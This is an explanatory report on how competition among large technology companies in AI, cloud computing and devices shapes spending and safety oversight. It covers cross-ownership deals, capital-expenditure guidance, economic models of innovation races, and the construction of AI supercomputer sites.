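# Competition among large technology companies in AI, robotics and connected devices, and its effect on safety and oversight

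## The companies, what they build and what they compete for

A few very large technology companies are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI), and several of them also compete to sell the robots, self-driving cars and household devices that AI controls. Together they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it on data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips that train AI models and then run them for customers. An AI supercomputer is a data centre, or a linked group of them, whose chips can work together on one training run. Companies need one to train a frontier model, which is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

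People who welcome the competition point to better and cheaper products. Critics, some of whom work at the companies, fear that it leaves too little time to find out whether the products are safe. The companies' own safety work includes testing, security, monitoring, the safety engineering of physical products, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Regulators, courts and independent evaluators provide oversight from outside. Competition can weaken both. A company in a hurry can cut its own testing at short notice, and although it can't cut a regulator's work, it can release products faster than the regulator can examine them.

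### Who does what

| Role | Main companies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta | Run data centres on the largest scale; the first three rent computing power to other companies |
| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Train frontier models, including the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok series |
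| Suppliers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC | Design or manufacture AI chips and memory |
| Makers of robots, cars and devices | Tesla, Apple, Samsung | Sell the machines through which people meet AI outside a web browser |
| Chinese firms | Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi | Cover all of these roles among them |

Most of the big companies work in more than one of these areas. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo, designs its own AI chips, and sells home speakers and cameras. Amazon runs a cloud business and a large fleet of warehouse robots, develops its own chips and AI models, sells Echo speakers, and owns the robotaxi company Zoox. Meta trains AI models and sells glasses with built-in cameras.

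The Chinese companies overlap in much the same way. Huawei makes AI chips and phones and runs a cloud service, while Xiaomi sells phones, home appliances and electric cars. DeepSeek and Moonshot resemble OpenAI and Anthropic more closely, since models are their main business. Unlike those two, they publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

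### Who owns, funds and supplies whom

Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because the company had to publish a prospectus to list its shares on the stock market on November 19, 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) draws on the prospectus to put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Neither company can vote with those shares, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class.

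Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Google's Gemini models and Amazon's Nova models also compete with Anthropic's Claude. The prospectus describes these partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and warns that they may put their own computing needs first or learn things that help their competing products.

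Anthropic's other suppliers have also invested in it. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), a group of chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the listing, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Microsoft and Nvidia had already committed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in late 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

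OpenAI has some of the same backers but a different structure, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27%, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, though that figure dates from October 2025 and later investors may have diluted it. OpenAI has committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

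A contract change in April 2026 allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud as well, and Amazon has since completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the deal as Amazon trading capital for demand for its computing power. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June, so it may soon have public shareholders too.

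Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and also sell their own AI products. Microsoft (2026) recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in one quarter. The commentator Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as hedges that let a company profit from someone else's models if its own disappoint.

Elon Musk's companies are a separate group. SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Musk holds about 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only around 20% at Tesla, according to *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). The two companies work together on chips and AI. On December 7 they ended merger talks after failing to agree on a price. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, cautions that the announcement could be part of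 the bargaining.

SpaceX also rents computing power to its rivals. Heffernan (2026) reports in *SpaceX Is an AI Company Now* that three customers, including Anthropic and Alphabet, pay it $2.32 billion a month. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from an investment firm's news site that is bullish on the company.

These ties soften the rivalry between the companies, because a company that owns part of an AI developer and rents it computing power gains when the developer does well. It gains most when the developer grows quickly and needs more chips, so the ties don't give anybody much reason to want a slower pace. The cross-ownership also worries competition officials. Lina Khan, who opened a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into these deals while chairing the agency, said in November that the stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

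### How data centres, robots and devices connect

A feedback loop connects AI models, robots and household gadgets. Companies train the models in data centres, robots and gadgets use them, and the sensors on those machines send back data that can improve the next version of the models.

A home assistant, a speaker that answers questions and controls the lights, is part of the Internet of Things, the broad name for physical products with sensors, software and a network connection. The company that makes the speaker first trains a large model in a data centre. The speaker carries only a small model, which detects a wake word. When it detects that word, the speaker sends the next few seconds of audio to a data centre, where bigger models turn the sound into text, identify the request to switch off the hall light, and send the command to the lamp.

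The company's servers may record what the person asked, what the system did, and whether the person repeated the request more loudly, which suggests that the system failed. Engineers collect these failures, have people or other models supply the right answers, and train the next version on the corrected examples. The company then sends the new software to every speaker it has sold.

A delivery robot goes round the same loop, but it can't wait for a distant server when a child steps onto the pavement, so it has to carry enough computing power to steer and brake by itself. It can upload the video of the near miss later. Some companies now aim to build a robot foundation model, a large model trained on varied data that can control different robots in many tasks. Robots already at work are especially valuable as a source of training data, because the internet holds vast amounts of text but few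 recordings of what a robot's joints and sensors did while it picked up a cup.

Companies can send updates to their devices more easily than they can use data from those devices to improve their models. Privacy law and customers' settings limit what a company may collect, labelling the data costs money, and repeated routine requests, such as those for the weather, improve a model very little. Updates reach the whole fleet within days, including any that introduce faults.

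Alphabet owns every stage of this loop. Most other companies have to buy or borrow the stages they lack, which helps explain the appeal of a merger between Tesla and SpaceX. Berkowitz writes that the combined company could have advanced AI, robotics and connectivity, among other things.

### Three contests under one name

Talk of "the AI race" usually runs together three contests with different prizes.

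Companies compete to build capacity, meaning data centres, chips and the electricity to run them. The company with the most can train larger models, serve more customers and rent out what is left. Firms book this capacity years ahead. Microsoft reported $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun as of June 2026. A company that comes second can still rent out its spare capacity, even to rivals, as SpaceX does. But supply is limited because many components of digital infrastructure are so specialised that only a few manufacturers make them (Bennett School, 2026), and a chip that goes to one buyer isn't available to another. In a shortage, the owner of the data centre decides which customers wait, a risk Anthropic warns about in its prospectus.

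Companies also compete to be the first to reach a capability, such as a model that can do most AI research by itself. People disagree deeply about how much the winner would gain. It may be able to charge higher prices and recruit more easily for a few months, until the others catch up. The gain could be much larger if AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, in which the leader gains dominant power over everyone else. The Lowy Institute's *Is the Development of AI Really a 'Race'?* (2026) discusses that idea alongside the power that nuclear weapons confer, but suggests that it may be too simple to expect one definitive winner.

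A company's willingness to delay a product for testing depends heavily on how long its leaders expect a lead to last. If they expect a few months of extra sales, they can weigh the sales lost to another month of testing against the risk of skipping it, but if they think the lead might be permanent, almost any delay looks reckless. Leaders who trust themselves more than their rivals can even conclude that hurrying is the responsible choice.

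The remaining contest is to put products into use first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey of AI dangers, lists the usual rewards of being early: market share, access to the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. Talented people are probably attracted more by a company's technical capability than by its sales. The other rewards go to companies with machines in homes and on roads. A company can win them without the best model if it controls the phone or cloud account through which people buy. Amazon, for example, earns money by reselling Claude to its cloud customers, even if they never choose Amazon's own model, Nova.

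The contests also put pressure on different kinds of safety work. Companies racing to build more capable models spend less time testing them before release. Companies racing to release products run shorter road trials and have less time to secure devices against hackers. Building capacity does not directly threaten either kind of safety work, but it creates bills that companies can pay only by growing fast.

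### When competition becomes a race

Race dynamics occur when each competitor moves faster or spends more because its rivals do, or because it expects them to. A company that builds a data centre for customers who are already queueing is competing in the ordinary way. The data centre is part of a race if the company would have delayed it, or built a smaller one, had its rivals not been expanding. The two cases can look identical from outside, so it is hard to test whether a company is racing.

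Grey and Segerie describe how such a situation can reduce safety. One company reduces its testing to release sooner, which improves its own prospects and worsens everyone else's, so the others reduce theirs to keep up. All of them end up doing less safety work than they would have liked, and their relative positions hardly change. Competition doesn't have to end this way, and the survey cites the drug industry as a counterexample. Drug makers also race to market, but regulators reject poorly tested medicines and courts make companies pay for harmful ones, so a company gains little by skipping the tests. On this account, the danger comes from rivalry combined with weak oversight.

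More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any developer from slowing down alone. The petition is good evidence of what the signatories expect their rivals to do, but it doesn't establish how much safety work has suffered.

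Some scholars object to describing AI development as a "race". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict between states. They look for other ways to describe it that would favour cooperation. Talk alone could start a race because race dynamics, by definition, require only the expectation of one. A company that believes its rivals are speeding up will speed up too, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

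The word "race" also serves technology companies' interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces how these companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. One of its examples is an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, rejects the label in its subtitle. It describes a struggle with no set end, in which states and firms that already control the infrastructure use it to keep their advantage.

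Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede the objection's main limit, which is that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, such as companies bidding for the same small pool of researchers.

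## Why each company raises its spending when its rivals do

Companies record spending on data centres as capital expenditure, which is money used to buy long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and factories. Each quarter, the hyperscalers publish guidance, a forecast of what they will spend that year, which investors and rivals read closely.

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $640 billion or so, and by October that had risen to at least $720 billion.

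| Billions of dollars | 2026 guidance, January–February | 2026 guidance, July | 2026 guidance, October | Spent, July–September | On 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | will "increase significantly" |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | No dollar figure |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (outside estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | No dollar figure |
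| Total | 630–660 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 | |

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks these figures, and the companies' own statements agree with them. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) contains the February range, and Meta (2026) gave the July range in its second-quarter results. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports Meta's October range. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the $170 billion figure on a call with analysts, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft's January figure is the weakest because it is Fitzgerald's own estimate.

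The companies don't all calculate capital expenditure in the same way. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while its third-quarter total includes finance leases. Only about 65% of that total went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Capital expenditure also leaves out most of what the companies have promised to buy or rent in later years.

Still, spending is growing quickly. Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion in 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and Alphabet spent $91.4 billion, less than half its plan for 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst quoted by Gerut, forecasts $1.2 trillion for all technology infrastructure, up from $404 billion in 2025. Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its 2026 guidance in October,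 because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

When several very rich companies bid for the same memory chips, the price rises, and each has to spend more to get the machines it had already planned, even if none is trying to match its rivals. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* (2026) reports that Amazon blamed the rising cost of memory chips for its $20 billion increase. Part of the growth in spending shown in the table therefore bought no extra computing power.

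### How a contest uses up its own prize

Economists began building formal models of innovation races in the late 1970s, with patents in mind. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Glenn Loury (1979) modeled identical firms that each pay a lump sum for research. A larger sum gives a firm a better chance of making the discovery in any given month, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that extra rivals bring the discovery forward, but that firms spend more than is best for society because each ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances of winning. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also showed that competition can make research move faster than is best for society.

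In a simpler model that leaves out time, firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Losers get nothing back. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying.

A firm that spends x, against rivals who together spend Y, wins with probability x/(x + Y). Its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. An extra dollar adds VY/(x + Y)² to its expected winnings, so it should go on spending until that gain has fallen to exactly one dollar. If all n firms are alike, Y equals (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives (n − 1)V/n² for each firm and (n − 1)V/n in total. For a prize of 100:

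| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two firms spend a combined half of the prize's value competing for it, and four spend three quarters. As more firms compete, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize.

The two firms would both gain from agreeing to spend less. If each spent 5, their odds would still be even and each could expect a profit of 45. But a firm that expects its rival to spend 5 does best by spending about 17. That gives it a 78% chance of winning and an expected profit of about 60, while the rival's expected profit falls to about 17. Each firm can work this out about the other, so the agreement would need some means of enforcement.

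So far the model explains why spending is high, but not why one firm's increase should lead to another's. The usual account of a race, in which each increase prompts another, only partly fits the model. If the prize is worth V and a rival spends Y, a firm's best reply is to spend √(VY) − Y. When V is 100 and the rival raises its spending from 9 to 16, the best reply rises from 21 to 24. It is still 24 when the rival spends 36, and falls to 16 when the rival spends 64. A firm that is ahead should therefore answer a challenger by spending more, but a firm that a rival has heavily outspent should cut back, because the prize is no longer worth the cost of catching up.

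If all the firms raise their budgets together, there must be another cause. They may now think the prize is bigger. When its value, V, doubles to 200, each of two firms doubles its spending to 50. A rival's new data centre can change executives' minds about the prize, since it suggests that the rival's engineers have seen something promising. Executives can't easily tell whether the rival is well informed or merely nervous, so a mistaken estimate could spread from one company to the next.

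A firm that loses may also lose existing business on top of the money it spent, as a search engine might if people switched to a rival's chatbot. Suppose this business is worth 100. The gap between winning and losing is then 200, and two firms again spend 50 each. On average, each ends up 50 worse off than before the contest. They compete anyway because a firm that stayed out would lose 100 for certain.

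The effect of rivals on spending also depends on when firms pay. In Loury's model, firms pay up front, and each spends less as more rivals join. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed only that assumption, having firms pay month by month until one wins, and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals. With more rivals, the race will probably end sooner, so a firm expects to pay a high monthly rate for less time. AI companies pay in both ways, since they buy buildings and chips at the start but can revise their research budgets every quarter.

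### Falling behind, catching up and waiting

Real companies can watch each other and respond. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), showed that their response depends on whether the follower can overtake the leader. When progress is steady and visible, a firm with a small lead can match any burst of effort by the follower and stay in front. The follower knows this, so it gives up at once, and the leader can ease off. If the follower has a real chance of leapfrogging, through a breakthrough or because the leader notices its extra effort too late, both firms keep working hard.

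*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two firms that take turns advancing towards a finishing line. For most starting positions, one firm drops out immediately and the other proceeds at the pace it would have chosen alone. The firm that stays in tends to be the one that is closer to the line, has lower costs or values the prize more. On this theory, rivalry drives up spending mainly when the firms are closely matched.

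A company in a close race has good reason to keep spending, and the AI race has been close. An analyst on Alphabet's February call described the models of the past couple of years as leapfrogging one another. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded in July that Google needed to improve at coding but rejected claims that it was losing.

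Apple behaves more like the firm that drops out. It held its capital expenditure steady in 2026 and chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its next generation of models. Apple is rich enough to build data centres on its rivals' scale, so its choice shows that a large technology company doesn't have to. It can pay to use a rival's models instead, but it then depends on a competitor.

A company can also wait. Chips improve every year and demand for AI is uncertain, so a firm that can't undo an investment has something to gain by holding off until it knows more. But a rival might succeed first in the meantime. Helen Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that this competition has two possible outcomes. In one, the fear of being second makes a firm invest early. In the other, both firms wait even longer than a firm with no rival would, because each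 knows that investing first would set off a patent race.

The second outcome means that rivals can hold back without an agreement, as long as none of them has started building. The hyperscalers are already far into building, so a company that pauses now falls behind while the others continue.

### Where AI departs from the models

The simple contest has one winner, but AI could easily have several, as cloud computing does, which would lower the stakes. If the winner of the two-firm contest gets 100 but the runner-up still earns 60, the firms compete only for the difference of 40, and each spends 10 instead of 25. The shareholdings that link the companies also lower the stakes.

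Firms that lose the contest keep their data centres and can rent them out, which pushes spending up. If a firm can recover half of its outlay, each dollar it spends costs it only 50 cents, so two firms spend 50 each instead of 25. Each still loses 25 after recovering half, but the data centres they build are twice as large.

How much of its spending a company could recover depends on what it bought and when it has to sell. In the third quarter about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last about six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. A building may keep its value for decades, but a company that stops competing late will own a lot of ageing chips. If its rivals stop at the same time, there may be few buyers for those chips.

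The size of the prize isn't fixed either. Extra capacity can lower the price of AI services and shrink every company's profits, but it can also make new uses affordable and enlarge the market. The whole case for the spending depends on which effect is stronger, and the contest model leaves that out.

### Are they following rivals or customers?

The companies say their budgets are growing for a much simpler reason: customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. The evidence for this is strong.

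A cloud company's backlog is the work that customers have contracted for but not yet received. In the third quarter of 2025, the backlog was $200 billion for AWS and $155 billion for Google Cloud, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025). Microsoft's figure, which covers all its commercial contracts, was $392 billion. Google Cloud's backlog had reached $240 billion by the end of that year.

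Revenue has risen along with the spending. Google Cloud grew by 48% in the last quarter of 2025 and by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to demand for AI infrastructure and services. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that it grew by 103% in the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, and that its operating income roughly tripled. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 48%. This growth suggests that the companies are not building only to keep up appearances.

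Google and Microsoft have also reported shortages of capacity. Pichai said in February that he expected Google to be short all year, and that how far it could close the gap depended on what it had built in earlier years. Hood said in October that Microsoft still had "demand that exceeds supply". If data centres take years to build and the existing ones are full, the companies would be raising their budgets even without rivals.

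But some of the customers are in the AI race too. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, listed AI labs first among the buyers behind its "extraordinary demand". Anthropic's spending commitment to Google equals about half of Google Cloud's entire backlog at the end of 2025, and Anthropic needs the computing power partly to keep up with OpenAI and with Google itself. To the cloud company, such an order is ordinary demand, even if the customer placed it because of the race. To the extent that its orders come from AI developers, the size of the backlog therefore partly reflects the race.

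Alphabet is short of computing power, and on the July call its managers said they give priority to developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Search, YouTube and Cloud share the rest, according to the Chinese-language summary in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). If Alphabet cared only about filling existing orders, it would serve its paying customers first. It may expect better models to earn more in the long run, but its managers also described the competition at the frontier as fierce. According to the same summary, Alphabet is renting outside capacity to serve large customers, at a high short-term cost.

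Meta's spending is even harder to explain by orders, because it doesn't have an established cloud business. It still raised the bottom of its spending range by $20 billion between January and October. Its shares fell by 8% after its July results, which EMARKETER attributed to AI spending without a clear source of revenue. Meta does use AI to sell more advertising, which is demand of a sort. But its managers admit that its new Muse models are expensive to run and will become profitable only once their revenue grows and their running costs fall.

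### The strain on cash

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure. For years the big technology companies had large surpluses of it. In July Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow in at least a decade, a shortfall of $5.9 billion, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). The shortfall grew the next quarter, when capital expenditure came to 121% of the cash that Alphabet's operations produced, as Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company sold bonds and new shares to cover the difference.

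Some of that drop had other causes, such as tax payments and a growing stock of goods. But even if operations had brought in as much cash as a year earlier, Alphabet would have been about $3 billion short.

Amazon still had $11.2 billion of free cash flow in 2025. That figure was minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), and minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, according to Chittum. Meta's free cash flow was also negative in the third quarter. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion.

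These figures show that the largest companies are spending more than their spare cash. They don't show whether a company is borrowing sensibly, because its data centres are full and customers are waiting, or in a panic. In late 2025, an investment manager could still argue in Axios' *What's next for the Big Tech stocks?* that the richest companies could simply pause if they built too much. The manager thought the danger lay with companies that borrowed to build, and Alphabet is now one of them.

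Investors have started to object to the spending. After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% and Amazon's by about 7%, although slower growth in search advertising was a large part of the reason for Alphabet's fall. Both companies kept their plans for 2026 and said they would spend more in 2027.

### What executives say, and what would settle it

Several chief executives have said that they would rather build too much than too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai of Google said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", partly because Google could find other uses for the infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too little was the greater risk. He said Meta would be unprepared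 if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived earlier than it had planned for.

Zuckerberg's reasoning fits a race. Pichai's fits either explanation, because a cloud company that builds too little also loses customers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, talks mostly about the size of the market. In October Jassy called it a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that growth over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the world doesn't work that way. All three were defending their budgets in public, so their remarks are better evidence of how they justify the spending than of how they decided on it. On the February call an analyst asked Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, whether the company aimed for a particular level of free cash flow. Ashkenazi described a "highly rigorous framework" that weighs internal needs, customers' needs and the company's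 financial health, but didn't name a target.

The simultaneous rise in the four budgets is weak evidence that the companies are reacting to each other, because good news about AI would have raised all four anyway. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how much of their computing power goes to training their own frontier models, how much goes to paying customers, and what share of the backlog comes from AI developers. Their response to weaker demand would also be useful evidence. If machines stood idle and rental prices fell, a company following its customers should cut its plans, while one racing its rivals would keep building.

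The clearest test would be how companies respond when a rival is delayed for reasons unrelated to the market for AI, such as a planning dispute that holds up a data centre for a year. If they slow down too, they were probably building to keep up with it. Microsoft's late deliveries in October were a small event of this kind, and Amazon reaffirmed its own plan the next day. But $5 billion is a small change among plans of this size, and Amazon may have a reason to build more if customers whom Microsoft can't serve turn to it instead. A long delay at Meta would be more informative, because Meta has few cloud customers to lose.

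## How the money becomes supercomputers, and why slowing down becomes costly

A company that raises its budget today usually gets the extra computing power one to four years later, because it first has to find land and electricity, obtain permits, order chips and put up buildings. By the end it has made many commitments that are expensive to break.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks 99 AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company filings. It ranks them by IT power, the electricity their computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. The 99 sites have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

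### One site, from bare ground to training run

OpenAI's largest supercomputer is in Abilene, Texas. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion venture between OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. OpenAI uses the machines but doesn't own them. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe develops the campus, and Oracle buys and runs the computers.

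Developers have to arrange electricity before almost everything else. A utility must check that its lines can carry the load and then build a substation to deliver it. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, in place since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. It could supply two of the eight planned buildings. The builders added a one-gigawatt substation for the others and built a gas power plant on the site.

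Land clearing began at the end of May 2024. Oracle started delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, when the first building was nearly finished, and Epoch AI thinks three months was long enough to install 50,000 chips. The building went into use in late September, 16 months after clearing began. The second followed in December, two more in May 2026 and another two by September. Epoch AI estimates the last two went into use around November 1. Most of the campus repeats the first building, and each building draws about 103 megawatts and cost about $3.9 billion.

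Once the racks are in place, technicians wire them into a single machine. Training a frontier model divides one calculation among tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so a faulty chip or a slow cable can hold up all the others. Engineers run small jobs first and replace the parts that fail. During the full training run, they regularly save copies of the partly trained model so that they lose hours of work in a crash rather than weeks.

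Some companies extend the network beyond one site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated links that let its Fairwater data centres in different states work on the same training run. A company that can do this doesn't have to find all the electricity for a run in one place.

The Abilene site was built quickly. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), using Epoch AI's data, reports that sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI allows 150 days for a typical building to go from a finished roof to working computers. The construction times are counted from when bare earth is visible by satellite, so they leave out the search for land and power. At Abilene, the substation was already two years old at that point.

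### The largest sites of late 2026

| Site | Chip owner and main users | IT power, MW | Cost so far, $bn | Land clearing to first operation | Planned MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX; also used by Anthropic and Cursor | 1,246 | about 47 | 8 months | 1,531 (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 39.3 | 16 months | 1,925 (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 31.2 | 16 months | 824 |
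| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 25.6 | 41 months | 1,022 (2028) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft; probably also OpenAI | 636 | 24.1 | 30 months | 636 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft; probably also OpenAI | 369 | 14.0 | 33 months | 2,263 (2028) |
| New Albany, Ohio | Google | 333 | 12.6 | 38 months | 333 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | – | 48 months (expected) | 2,064 (2029) |

All of these figures are Epoch AI's estimates or follow from them. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, so Colossus 2 may not be ahead of New Carlisle. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, an Epoch AI chart from early November, ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2.

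The cost figures are even rougher. They come to about $38 million per megawatt at every site, so we can't use them to tell which company builds more cheaply. The $47 billion figure for Colossus 2 is that rate multiplied by the site's latest power figure.

Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle draws more electricity than Abilene but has less capacity, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at the equivalent of 818,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with just over a million at Abilene.

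Google ranks low partly because its sites are counted separately. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* lists that campus at 333 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* lists another 303 megawatts in the same part of Ohio. Together they would equal the power of Microsoft's Atlanta site.

Google broke ground at New Albany in March 2021 and Meta at Prometheus in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released and companies began rushing to build, so the build times at those sites may not show how fast companies can build now. But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the start of clearing at that site to April 2023, well into the boom, and the site still took two and a half years. The eight-month build at Colossus 2 is exceptional.

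The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The biggest planned site in the table, in Wisconsin, is expected to cost $85.7 billion by the time Microsoft finishes it in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

### Waiting for electricity

The main bottleneck is now power, and Meta's Hyperion data center is the clearest example. By September 2026, three of its nine halls were complete and their cooling was almost finished. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* doesn't assume any of them will be running until the end of 2028, when the local utility, Entergy, expects to finish two gas power plants next door.

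Chips are also scarce, but a late chip delivery may leave one hall empty for a few months, while a missing power plant can delay the whole campus. At Abilene, the chips began to arrive before the first building was ready for them.

Delays are common across the industry. The research firm Sightline Climate found that data centres totalling about 16 gigawatts were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction when it counted. A quarter of the capacity due in 2025 had already been delayed. These figures come from a summary by Archdesk, a construction-software vendor, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the gap between planned capacity and capacity under construction.

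It is also unclear who will pay for the new power supply. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Entergy has backed away from promises that its other customers won't pay for the infrastructure Hyperion needs. It also reports that on November 3 voters across the United States rejected data-centre projects in their communities. Local opposition could therefore also limit how quickly data centres are built.

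### Shortcuts

Companies save months of construction in several ways. They take over existing buildings, as xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) did at Colossus 2. They rent halls from specialist developers, as Meta does for part of Prometheus. Amazon cools New Carlisle with outside air, so it doesn't need much of the usual cooling equipment.

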